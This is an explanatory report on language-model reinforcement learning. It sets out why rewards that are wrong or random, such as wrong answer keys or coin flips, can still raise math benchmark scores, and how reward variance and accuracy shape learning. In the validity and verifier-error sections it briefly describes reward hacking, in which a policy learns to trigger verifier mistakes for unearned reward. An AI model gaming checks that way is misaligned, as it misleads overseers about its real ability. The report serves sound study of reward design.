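# Sufficient and Valid Training Signals: When a Wrong Signal Still Produces Capability Gains

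## What "sufficient" and "valid" mean for a training signal

A training signal is the label, reward or score that determines how a machine-learning system changes as it learns. A person may supply it, for instance by labelling a photograph "cat". For recent language models, it is more often a number that a program or a second model assigns to each text the system produces. Its designers usually hope that the signal measures a quality they care about, such as the correctness of a solution, and that training on it will improve the system.

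A training signal can be sufficient without being valid. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, by rewarding it only for particular wrong answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 24.1 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the same procedure rewarded correct answers.

That reward was sufficient for a gain of 24.1 points, but it was not a valid measure of correctness. This report uses "sufficient" and "valid" to distinguish whether a signal produces a gain from whether it measures correctness. The two words are not a standard pair. Researchers write about reward accuracy, label noise, proxies and spurious rewards (rewards with little, no or negative correlation with correctness), and they often use the same word for both questions.

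### How a reward changes a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and therefore to every possible output. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs, and shifts that distribution towards outputs that receive reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a *verifier*, a program or model that marks an output as correct or incorrect. For a mathematics problem, the verifier typically compares the final answer with a key and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. When a program can't check the output, as with an essay, a language model can score it as a *judge*.

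The *ground truth reward* is the one that exactly expresses what the designer wants. The *proxy reward* is the one used in training, and the two may differ. Papers on mathematical reasoning often call any reward based on correct answer labels "ground truth". That usage is fine if the designer wants only correct final answers. If the designer wants sound reasoning, a reward based on correct labels is a proxy, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful derivation.

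Shao and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and so did the team behind *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a study of spurious rewards and test leakage. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of outputs from the policy. The verifier scores them. The algorithm then turns each reward *r* into an *advantage*, which expresses how much better that output did than the rest of its group:

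advantage = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

The update raises the probability of tokens in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in outputs with a negative one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gives an objective in which each token contributes its advantage multiplied by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. A clip removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 in a single update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model.

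Suppose a problem has the answer 12, and the policy produces eight outputs: two end in 12, four in 15, one in 9 and one in 20. With a correct key the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct output gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each incorrect one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Other signals give the same eight outputs different advantages:

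| Outputs | Correct key | Correct key, but the verifier accepts 9 | Wrong key (15) | Reward of 1 for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ending in 12 | +1.73 | +1.29 | −1 | 0 |
| Four ending in 15 | −0.58 | −0.77 | +1 | 0 |
| One ending in 9 | −0.58 | +1.29 | −1 | 0 |
| One ending in 20 | −0.58 | −0.77 | −1 | 0 |

A single verifier mistake weakens the push towards the correct outputs and pushes equally hard towards one incorrect output. The wrong answer key is worse because it pushes the model away from the correct outputs exactly as hard as from the stray ones. Shao and colleagues did something close to this. They took the model's most common answer to each training problem, kept the problems where that answer was wrong, and rewarded outputs that matched it. In the last column, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group (implementations guard against the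 division by zero).

Adding the same amount to all eight rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, does not change the advantages. A verifier that is too harsh by the same amount on every output to a prompt therefore trains the policy just as a fair one would, because only its comparisons within the group have to be right. The advantage applies to the whole output, so a reward that is wrong about the answer can still strengthen something useful. When an output ending in 15 gets +1, the layout, the choice of method and several correct lines of algebra before the slip all become more probable too.

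### Sufficiency

A signal is sufficient when a stated model, trained on it with a stated algorithm and budget, achieves a stated gain on a stated measure. Without those conditions the claim is too vague to test. On OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards left accuracy roughly flat, although the procedure was the one that had worked on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The budget matters as well: a smaller Qwen model began to gain from random rewards only after about 100 training steps, so an experimenter who stopped at step 50 would have called them insufficient. So does the measure. On AIME 2025, a competition with questions newer than the models' training data, correct labels had a clear lead, and the other rewards moved scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. (Whether a higher benchmark score is a gain in capability is a further question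 about the benchmark's own validity.)

In *The New Associationism*, a philosophical paper on what deep learning implies about human learning, Rothschild (2026) notes that almost any learning problem can be given some evaluative signal. For him, the interesting question is whether the signal is precise and tractable enough to drive learning in practice.

"The signal was sufficient" is still ambiguous. It can mean that training with the signal improved the model, or that the *information in the signal* produced the gain, so that a run without that information would have done worse. Here, "sufficient" has the first, weaker meaning. A control run tests the second. If an otherwise identical run with random rewards also improves the model, part of the improvement needs no information about correctness. The *signal-specific gain* is the original run's gain minus the control's.

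Shao and colleagues report that random rewards raised the accuracy of the model in the opening case by 21.4 points on MATH-500. Subtracting that amount leaves a signal-specific gain of 2.7 points for the wrong-answer reward and 7.7 for correct labels. A gain of 2.7 points is small enough that it might disappear in repeat runs. The wrong-answer reward was sufficient in the first sense, but there is little evidence that it contributed anything, as the second sense requires. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion, that clipped updates under random rewards mostly change the policy's entropy, or how widely it spreads its probability over different outputs. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends spurious-reward baselines as a standard diagnostic control.

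The signal-specific gain measures what the information in the signal adds beyond the effect of the training procedure, which may differ from what that information could achieve alone. If random rewards and correct labels both bring out the same dormant habit, subtracting the random-reward gain counts the habit as an effect of the procedure, even though correct labels might have brought it out through a different mechanism.

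### Validity

A signal is valid when its scores track the intended quality for the outputs on which it is used. The concept comes from psychological testing, where examiners cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly and have to rely on scores, as reward designers do. *Psychometrics* (Borsboom and Molenaar, 2015) gives the textbook definition that an instrument is valid if and only if it measures what it should measure. It distinguishes validity from reliability, which is an instrument's tendency to give the same result for the same case under the same circumstances. The wrong answer key in the table is perfectly reliable because it marks the same output the same way every time, but it is not a valid measure of correctness.

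Psychometricians largely agree about reliability and have argued over validity for decades. Three positions in that argument make different demands on a reward.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used the term "construct" for an attribute that has no accepted measure. To show that a test measures anxiety, researchers show that its scores relate to other observations as a theory of anxiety predicts. In the paper's illustration, the scores correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .55 with loss of intellectual efficiency under electric shock, and hardly at all with social class. The laws that tie a construct to observations and to other constructs form its *nomological network*. On this view, validity is a matter of degree and can sometimes be bounded. If a creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity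 by definition excludes such knowledge, then at least 16 per cent (.40 squared) of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. The same calculation applies to a language-model judge whose scores correlate .40 with answer length, if length is no part of quality.

Cronbach and Meehl also cite a rule about coaching from the psychometrician Gulliksen. If coaching raises test scores and improves the pupil's intellectual functioning at school, the test has validity as a measure of that functioning; if it raises only the test scores, the test has poor validity. Training a policy on a reward is much like coaching a pupil on a test, but the rule fails for the wrong-answer reward. Training on that reward improved performance on an independent set of problems. By the rule, this result would support the reward's validity, even though the reward gives correct answers 0. With language models, improvement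 after training can therefore be worthless as evidence that the reward measures the ability that improved.

Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on test scores, not of the test itself, and that the consequences of those actions are part of the evidence. On this account, a verifier can be valid only for a particular interpretation or use. It might be good enough to rank finished models but unfit to train one. Messick describes two ways validity can fail. An assessment may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as an answer key leaves out the quality of the reasoning. Or its scores may respond to something extraneous. For example, clues in a task's format can let some people answer correctly for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant easiness. The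 counterpart in RLVR is an *exploitable error*, a verifier mistake that the policy can learn to trigger for unearned reward.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject most of this framework. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, validity is a property of the test, and validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores rather than collecting correlations with other attributes.

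These accounts of validity disagree about Shao and colleagues' format reward, which gives a score of 1 to any output with a non-empty answer box, whatever is in the box. Cronbach and Meehl would ask how the score relates to other signs of mathematical skill, and would consider the reward partly valid if the correlation were decent. Messick would accept the score as evidence that the model follows instructions, but not that it solves problems. Borsboom and colleagues would call it invalid as a measure of correctness, even in a sample where every boxed answer happened to be right, because correctness plays no part in producing the score.

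The causal account is the most useful of the three for rewards because training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, which hardly happens to a candidate sitting an exam. Boxing an answer may correlate with correctness in the untrained model's outputs, but that correlation can vanish once the policy has learned to box anything. Training is less likely to break the link between score and correctness when correctness causes the score. Messick's point still holds, though. Larroulet Philippi, a critic of Borsboom and colleagues, argues that even a causal definition has to mention the purpose that creates the need for measurement. In GRPO, that purpose is to compare outputs within a group, so a reward can get the relative difficulty of two problems badly wrong and still be valid for training. This is why the definition includes the condition "for the outputs on which it is used".

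Researchers usually check a learned judge by measuring its agreement with held-out human labels. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) shows that learned models with comparable predictive performance can measure systematically different things, and that the differences become visible when the data shift. In its thought experiment, two learned thermometers both pass a standard accuracy check but disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature, and neither reliably measures temperature. Two judges with the same agreement rate could likewise differ systematically on the unusual outputs that training goes on to produce.

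Logic and statistics use these words in other senses. *What is validity in social science* (2020), a blog post, names ten kinds of validity, including logical validity. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. This definition does not apply to a reward, which has no premises. In statistics, a *sufficient statistic* is a summary of data that keeps everything the data contain about an unknown parameter. For independent tosses of one coin, the number of heads is sufficient for the coin's bias, because the order of the tosses adds no information about it. Statistical sufficiency concerns only information, whereas a training signal is sufficient only relative to a particular learner and may carry no information about correctness.

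### Four combinations and two bad inferences

If the designer wants correct final answers and a gain of 29.1 points on MATH-500, a correct answer key is both valid and sufficient for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The wrong-answer reward is invalid, but it is sufficient for most of that gain on the same model. On OLMo2-7B it is neither valid nor sufficient. The reward is invalid for both models because it marks correct answers 0, but whether it is sufficient depends on the model being trained.

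The remaining combination, valid but insufficient, can occur even when every component works correctly. If the problems are so hard that all eight of the policy's outputs are wrong, a flawless verifier gives each one a reward of 0. Because the rewards do not vary, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing.

People who confuse sufficiency with validity tend to make one of two mistakes. One is to conclude that a signal was right because the model learned from it, which is tempting for anyone promoting a new reward. A twenty-point gain by Qwen2.5-Math-7B does not show that the reward measures reasoning, because random rewards would also produce a similar gain.

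A model can learn from a wrong signal. Assuming otherwise is the more cautious mistake, but it would rule out useful methods. Shao and colleagues also trained on majority-vote labels, each being the most common of 64 answers that the untrained model gave to a problem. These labels can be wrong, but nobody has to write an answer key to get them. Training on them raised accuracy by 27.1 points, which was 5.7 points more than random rewards did. Correct labels beat random rewards by 7.7 points.

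## Mathematical results: why a signal's accuracy does not settle how well it teaches

On hard problems, a policy usually learns nothing from a group of outputs, even with a perfect verifier, because every output is wrong. If the policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance that a group of eight contains no correct output is 0.999⁸, or about 99.2 per cent. All eight rewards are then identical, so the group contributes no *gradient*, the direction in which training moves the model's parameters. At a success rate of one half, only 0.8 per cent of groups have identical rewards.

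Larger groups help only slowly, and with 64 outputs, 93.8 per cent of groups still contain no success. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that groups with identical rewards are common even when the verifier is correct. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out these groups so that they don't dilute an update, but filtering cannot supply the missing successes. A stronger policy could learn from the same verifier because more of its groups would contain a success.

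### Ranking accuracy and reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a more general version of this result that also covers graded rewards. They mainly study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs, developers fit a *reward model* to the comparisons, and the reward model scores the policy's outputs during training.

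Developers mostly evaluate a reward model by its *ranking accuracy*, the share of output pairs that it puts in the same order as the ground truth reward. Write *r* for the reward model, *g* for the ground truth reward, and *y* and *y*′ for two outputs to the same prompt. Then

accuracy = the probability that sign(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)) = sign(*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*′))

for a pair drawn from some chosen distribution. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. *Reward variance* measures exactly that:

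reward variance = E[(*r*(*y*) − *V*)²]

Here E is the average over outputs that the policy produces, and *V* is their average reward. The reward variance also equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently drawn outputs. Because the average is over the policy's own outputs, the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. A verifier that returns 0 or 1 has a reward variance of *p*(1 − *p*) when the success rate is *p*. This is 0.25 at a success rate of one half and about 0.001 at one in a thousand, so the sparse reward above has low variance.

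A simplified policy, called a tabular policy, shows why low variance slows learning. Each possible output has its own adjustable number, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and an output becomes more probable as its logit rises relative to the others. Exact gradient ascent changes the logit of *y* at the rate π(*y*)(*r*(*y*) − *V*), where π(*y*) is the output's current probability, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and *V* is the policy's expected reward. The squared length of the gradient is the sum of π(*y*)²(*r*(*y*) − *V*)² over all outputs. That sum can't exceed the sum of π(*y*)(*r*(*y*) − *V*)², which is the reward variance. When the variance is tiny, the gradient is therefore short and the policy barely changes.

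This leaves open the possibility that the gradient starts small and then grows quickly. Razin and colleagues rule it out by showing that the higher derivatives of the training objective vanish along with the gradient. Their Theorem 1 gives a minimum training time. For the average reward on a prompt to rise by a chosen amount,

time ≥ *C* / (average reward variance at the start of training)^(1/3)

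Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The constant *C* depends on the chosen amount, the maximum output length, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and how sensitive the network is to changes in its parameters. The bound applies to the ground truth reward as well as the proxy, and the proxy's accuracy does not appear in it. The theorem covers language models in general, but it assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The network could also become more sensitive during training, which would weaken the bound.

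Theorem 2, which applies only to tabular policies, compares two reward models. For any initial policy π₀, consider an output *y*⁺ whose ground truth reward exceeds the policy's average by more than the desired gain. There is a reward model with an accuracy of 1 under which achieving the gain takes arbitrarily long. Another has an accuracy of at most 2/*N*, where *N* is the number of possible outputs, but achieves the gain in a time of order 1/π₀(*y*⁺). This inaccurate model gives *y*⁺ a high score and can get every pair that does not include *y*⁺ wrong. High accuracy does not itself slow training, because a fuller version of the theorem covers almost any two accuracy values and shows that some rewards train quickly and others slowly at nearly every level of accuracy.

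Three outputs are enough to show the effect:

| Output | Initial probability | Ground truth reward | Compressed reward | Misordered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The compressed reward ranks all three pairs correctly and has a variance of 0.000061. The misordered reward puts C above B, so its accuracy is two thirds, but its variance is 0.1425, more than 2,000 times as large. For a tabular policy with exact gradients, the average ground truth reward initially rises at a rate of 0.0020 under the compressed reward and 0.0585 under the misordered one, which is about 30 times as fast.

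GRPO reverses this comparison because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In very large groups, the standard deviations would be 0.0078 and 0.377, and dividing by them changes the two initial rates to 0.254 and 0.155. The compressed reward is the ground truth reward divided by 100, plus 0.01, and neither operation changes GRPO's advantages. Division can't help when all the likely outputs receive the same score, as with the one-in-a-thousand problem, and it can also magnify noise. Razin and colleagues similarly warn that multiplying all rewards by a constant amplifies noise, which may dominate a sample-based gradient estimate when the true gradient is tiny.

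Their main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. Asking people to rate every output would have been expensive, so they let an existing reward model called ArmoRM stand in for the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. For a sixth, they took the ground truth reward and multiplied its scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which preserved every ranking. They put all the rewards on a common scale before training. The table gives the values for three of the five trained models, the sixth model and the ground truth:

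| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback outputs | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

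Training on the perfectly accurate but compressed reward raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the proxies worked better than training on the ground truth. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in ground truth reward, while accuracy on the policy's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

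These correlations come from about half a dozen reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. The negative correlation for accuracy therefore partly reflects the choice of models, and the researchers say that the relationship can differ for other sets. The algorithm matters too. They trained with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other samples but does not divide by the standard deviation. Under GRPO, the factor of 0.001 would cancel within each group, and the compressed reward should train about as well as the ground truth. They ran GRPO in a different experiment, which compared public reward models.

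In that experiment, the best reward model differed from one language model to another, as the paper's Theorem 3 predicts. RM-Gemma-2B, a public reward model that scored low on a standard accuracy benchmark, had the highest reward variance for every policy in the main comparison. It produced the largest increase in proxy reward but, because it was inaccurate, not in ground truth reward. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. In the Pythia runs, the ground truth reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and could start to fall.

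None of this applies when a reward model only selects outputs. In best-of-*N* sampling, the policy generates *N* candidates and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal here, because the size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect which candidate ranks first.

### Reward errors that speed up learning

High variance at the start does not guarantee fast learning either. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from the same Princeton group, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed which outputs gain probability during training. They proved that training on a wrong reward can raise the ground truth reward faster than training on the ground truth reward itself.

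An output's logit changes at the rate given above, π(*y*)(*r*(*y*) − *V*), which is its probability multiplied by its advantage. The logit of a common output of middling quality can therefore rise faster than that of a rare excellent one. In the simulations by Shang and colleagues, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre output has 0.8, and all others have −1. If the best output starts with a probability of 0.001, the mediocre one with 0.94, and the others together with 0.059, the average reward is 0.694. The best output's logit then rises at a rate of 0.0003, and the mediocre output's at 0.0996, over 300 times faster. Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so the best output becomes *less* likely even though its logit rises. Eventually the policy produces almost nothing but the mediocre output. At that point the rewards hardly vary, and escape takes a very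 long time.

If the mediocre output's reward is changed to −1, the average falls to −0.998, only the best output scores above it, and the policy moves straight towards that output. The new reward is wrong for 94 per cent of the outputs the policy initially produces. It also has a lower initial variance, 0.004 compared with 0.18 for the ground truth reward. Shang and colleagues note that an explanation based on initial variance would predict the opposite result. The ground truth reward starts with plenty of variance but loses it during training.

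Their Theorem 1 makes the gap precise. If the best output's initial probability π₀ is small enough, training on the ground truth reward takes at least on the order of π₀^(−14/13) to come close to the maximum. Training on the altered reward takes at most on the order of π₀^(−1). The difference between the two times can be arbitrarily large, but the guaranteed ratio grows slowly: at a probability of one in a million it is only about 2.9, before constants. (These are bounds, and the real delay can be much longer.)

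The theorem assumes exact gradients, a single prompt, and a linear softmax policy in which raising one output's logit does not change the others. A language model's outputs share parameters, so a change to one affects many. Shang and colleagues found that if the mediocre and best outputs have opposing features, the delay gets worse and the policy may never reach the best output. If their features are similar, rewarding the mediocre output does not necessarily interfere, and for extremely similar outputs it may even be necessary. Rewarding half of a correct proof, for example, might help the model reach the whole proof or lead it away from it.

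The full classification depends on the initial policy as much as on the reward:

| Reward error | Condition | Likely effect on the ground truth reward |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output scores above the best one | The policy can come to favour the bad output | Harmful: the proxy rises while real performance suffers |
| A bad output gets a middling score | It starts out more likely than the best output | Harmful: training can stall on it |
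| An output wrongly scores below the policy's initial average | It is not the best output | Usually benign, because it gains no probability |
| An output gets any wrong score | The policy hardly ever produces it | Benign |
| A mediocre output gets a low score | It starts out more likely than the best output | Beneficial |

The guarantee for rare outputs limits how far the wrong reward can pull the policy from where the correct reward would take it, but the initial probability it permits for those outputs shrinks exponentially with training time. In a long training run, an exploitable error could start out rare and still become common.

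Shang and colleagues applied the theory to partial credit. They added two formatting constraints to each prompt and trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with GRPO. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward allowed it to learn both. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

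In some runs with unequal constraints, however, the policy quickly learned both with partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. Shang and colleagues also cite a study by Sun and colleagues of problems that the initial policy almost never solves. In that study, starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing rewards gave better results than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout. Partial credit can therefore help with the one-in-a-thousand problem, as long as the policy does not get stuck on partial answers.

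If some ranking errors are harmless, a better accuracy measure should ignore them. Shang and colleagues proposed *harm-aware accuracy*, which does not count it as an error when a reward model ranks a worse output above a better one, as long as the worse output scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and checked how well each measure predicted the gain in ground truth reward, again measured by ArmoRM. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to outputs that the policy rarely produces did not help consistently. So the theory identifies real effects, but it is not yet a reliable way to pick a reward model.

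### Random verifier errors

The rewards so far have been fixed functions of the output. A verifier can also make mistakes at random. Let *a* be its false-positive rate, the chance that it accepts an incorrect output, and *b* its false-negative rate, the chance that it rejects a correct one. Assume these rates depend only on whether the output is correct, not on its wording, its length or the problem.

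An incorrect output then earns *a* on average, and a correct one earns 1 − *b*. The gap between them is

*J* = (1 − *b*) − *a* = 1 − *a* − *b*

Suppose a verifier with random errors gives incorrect outputs an average reward of *a* and correct outputs an average of *a* + *J*. The gap, *J*, is 1 for a perfect verifier. If the policy's success rate is *p*, the average reward over all outputs is *a* + *Jp*. Subtracting this average cancels *a* and leaves an expected advantage of *J*(1 − *p*) for correct outputs and −*Jp* for incorrect ones. A perfect verifier would give 1 − *p* and −*p*, so random errors multiply both expected advantages by *J*.

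With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, *J* = 0.5. If a quarter of the policy's outputs are correct, the average reward is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.325. Correct outputs earn 0.7 on average, which is 0.375 above the mean, and incorrect ones earn 0.2, which is 0.125 below it. With a perfect verifier, these differences would be 0.75 and −0.25, so the verifier's errors halve the differences but don't change their signs.

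Gupta and Joshi note that this factor is exact only when the algorithm subtracts the mean without rescaling. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change. In the example, the standard deviation rises from 0.433 to 0.468, so in large groups the signal shrinks to 46 per cent of its original strength instead of 50 per cent.

The extra factor matters much more on hard problems. Suppose only 1 per cent of outputs are correct. A harsh verifier that rejects half of the correct outputs and a lenient one that accepts half of the incorrect outputs both have *J* = 0.5 if they make no other mistakes. In large groups, GRPO's signal keeps about 71 per cent of its strength with the harsh verifier but only 10 per cent with the lenient one, whose false positives far outnumber the correct outputs and increase the standard deviation. This is consistent with the experimental finding that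 false positives tend to do more damage than false negatives at the same *J*.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses *J* to separate two regimes. When *J* is positive, errors mostly slow training down. When *J* is zero or negative, the policy stagnates or gets worse, and more computing power will not help.

Learning depends on the variance of the average reward across outputs. A reward decided by coin flips varies a great deal from one output to the next, but its average is the same for every output, so that variance is zero. Random errors multiply the variance of the average by *J*². In the example, it falls from 0.1875 to about 0.047, even though the individual rewards vary more than before.

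For coin-flip rewards, *J* is 0, so the theory predicts that they teach nothing about correctness. The 21.4-point gain that Shao and colleagues measured with random rewards must have come from something the theory leaves out. The independence assumption is just as important, because if the policy learns to trigger exploitable errors, the false-positive rate rises during training and a value of *J* measured at the start no longer describes the verifier.

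### Older results on replacing the true reward

Long before language models, researchers asked when a designer could safely train on something other than the true objective. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies an agent that moves through a series of states and receives a reward at each step. If the only reward comes at a distant goal, the agent rarely receives it, like a policy that solves one problem in a thousand. Small bonuses for progress can help, but poorly chosen ones can teach the wrong behaviour. The paper describes an agent riding a simulated bicycle that earned a bonus for moving towards its goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

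*Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds the bonus

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s*′. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. When the discounted bonuses along a path are added up, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If the potential at the end is zero, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. Every path from the same start receives the same total, so the best policy for the shaped reward is also the best for the original one. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: for any bonus that depends on states and actions but lacks this form, there is some environment and some reward for which it changes the best policy.

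When a language model receives one reward per complete output, the episode has a single step, and the shaping bonus is the same for every output to a prompt. GRPO removes this bonus when it subtracts the mean reward. Shaping becomes useful when intermediate steps receive rewards.

Shang and colleagues stress that the theorem concerns which policy is best and does not cover how quickly an agent will find it. A change that preserves the order of all policies can still slow training, as compressing the reward did in the three-output example, and one that alters the order can be harmless or helpful.

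The *optimal reward problem* takes the limits of the learner as its starting point. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separated the designer's objective, which they called fitness, from the reward that the agent learns from. The best reward is the one for which

the expected fitness of an agent trained on *r*, averaged over the environments it may face,

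is highest among the candidate rewards *r*. If fitness itself is one of the candidates, the best reward can't do worse. For an agent with unlimited time and computing power, there may be nothing to gain by using anything else. A limited agent can do strictly better with a different reward. In one of their simulations, an agent's fitness depended only on how often it was not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Within the agent's limited lifetime, a reward that also took thirst into account led to higher fitness than a reward based on hunger alone.

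In this report's terms, the optimal reward problem is to find the most sufficient signal for a particular learner, whether or not that signal is valid. But the search depends on a valid measure, because the designer has to compare candidate signals by training an agent on each one and measuring the agent's fitness. A designer who has to rely on a proxy often can't measure the true objective directly.

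## Experiments that train on random and incorrect rewards

Shao and colleagues, mainly from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, trained models on coin-flip rewards, from which a model should in theory learn nothing about correctness. They compared the results with those from four other rewards, keeping the rest of the procedure almost unchanged.

### The setup and the five rewards

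The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems with answers. In each round, the policy wrote 16 outputs for each of 64 problems, and GRPO used these 1,024 outputs for eight updates of 128 outputs each. Shao and colleagues left out the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model because it would have complicated the comparison. They scored the trained models on MATH-500 and on AMC and AIME, two harder sets of competition problems.

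Every reward was either 0 or 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B began with an accuracy of 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, and the table gives the gains in percentage points:

| Reward | An output earns 1 if | Gain after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | its answer matches the correct one | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.0 | 27.1 |
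| Incorrect label | its answer matches that most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Random | a fair coin lands heads | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a non-empty answer box | 22.0 | 13.8 |

On this model and this benchmark, a gain in accuracy is therefore no evidence that the reward was valid.

The ranking of the rewards is less certain. The format reward was ahead of the random one at step 150 but well behind it at step 300, so a shorter experiment would have reversed their order. With 500 test problems, the sampling error on a single accuracy score is about 2 points, as large as the gap between correct and majority-vote labels. The first version of the paper does not state how many random seeds (independent repetitions) were used for the main results. It reports several seeds only for a follow-up on random rewards, where the standard algorithm consistently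 produced gains.

The incorrect labels exist only for problems that the untrained model usually got wrong, so this run differed from the others in its problems as well as its reward. Shao and colleagues suggest two ways the labels could still have taught something useful. Many were close to the right answer, so the outputs that matched them contained largely correct reasoning. An output also had to end in an answer that the verifier could read in order to match a label, which makes the reward partly a format reward. In slides for a talk, they add that a few of the "incorrect" labels were variants of the correct answer that the answer-extraction software had failed to recognise.

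None of these objections applies to the coin-flip reward. Shao and colleagues also varied the probability of a reward. Every nonzero probability eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, while at zero the model did not change. At the lowest nonzero probability, one in a thousand, a round of 64 problems with 16 outputs each would contain about one reward, so only about one problem's group of outputs would contribute to the update.

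### Newer questions

The same trained models did much worse on newer questions. On AIME 2024, correct labels raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.3 points, the format reward by 10.3, and the random and incorrect rewards by 10.2 each. On the newer AIME 2025, most of the gain from the invalid rewards disappeared, while correct labels still produced the largest gain.

Each AIME set has only 30 questions, and Shao and colleagues warn that differences of less than about 2 points may mean nothing, even after averaging over eight attempts per question. But a drop from about 10 points to at most 4.5 is too large to dismiss as noise. Shao and colleagues suspect that the 2025 questions are further from what Qwen learned before reinforcement learning, so the invalid rewards had less existing knowledge to draw out. Another possible explanation is contamination, which occurs when a model's earlier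 training data includes test questions. Under either explanation, validity still matters, because only the reward that measured correctness kept its advantage on new questions.

### Other model families

Shao and colleagues repeated the five runs on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and eight models without Qwen2.5-Math's specialised training. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved under every reward except the random one. The two OLMo models' scores stayed roughly flat under the invalid rewards but improved substantially with correct labels, so these models could evidently learn from this procedure when the reward was valid. Llama models gained little from the invalid rewards or got worse. On AIME, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with correct or majority-vote labels.

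Correct labels were not always sufficient either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, barely improved under any reward, including the valid one. Shao and colleagues conjecture that the earlier training had already produced the gains this procedure could provide.

They then tested two published methods whose developers had reported large gains from very little supervision. *Test-time reinforcement learning* trains a model on the test problems without their answers and rewards responses that match the model's current majority answer. *One-shot reinforcement learning* uses a single training problem with a correct label, and it raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 26.0 points. On Qwen models, both methods roughly matched training with correct labels on the full dataset. With few exceptions, they produced no gain on the other model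 families.

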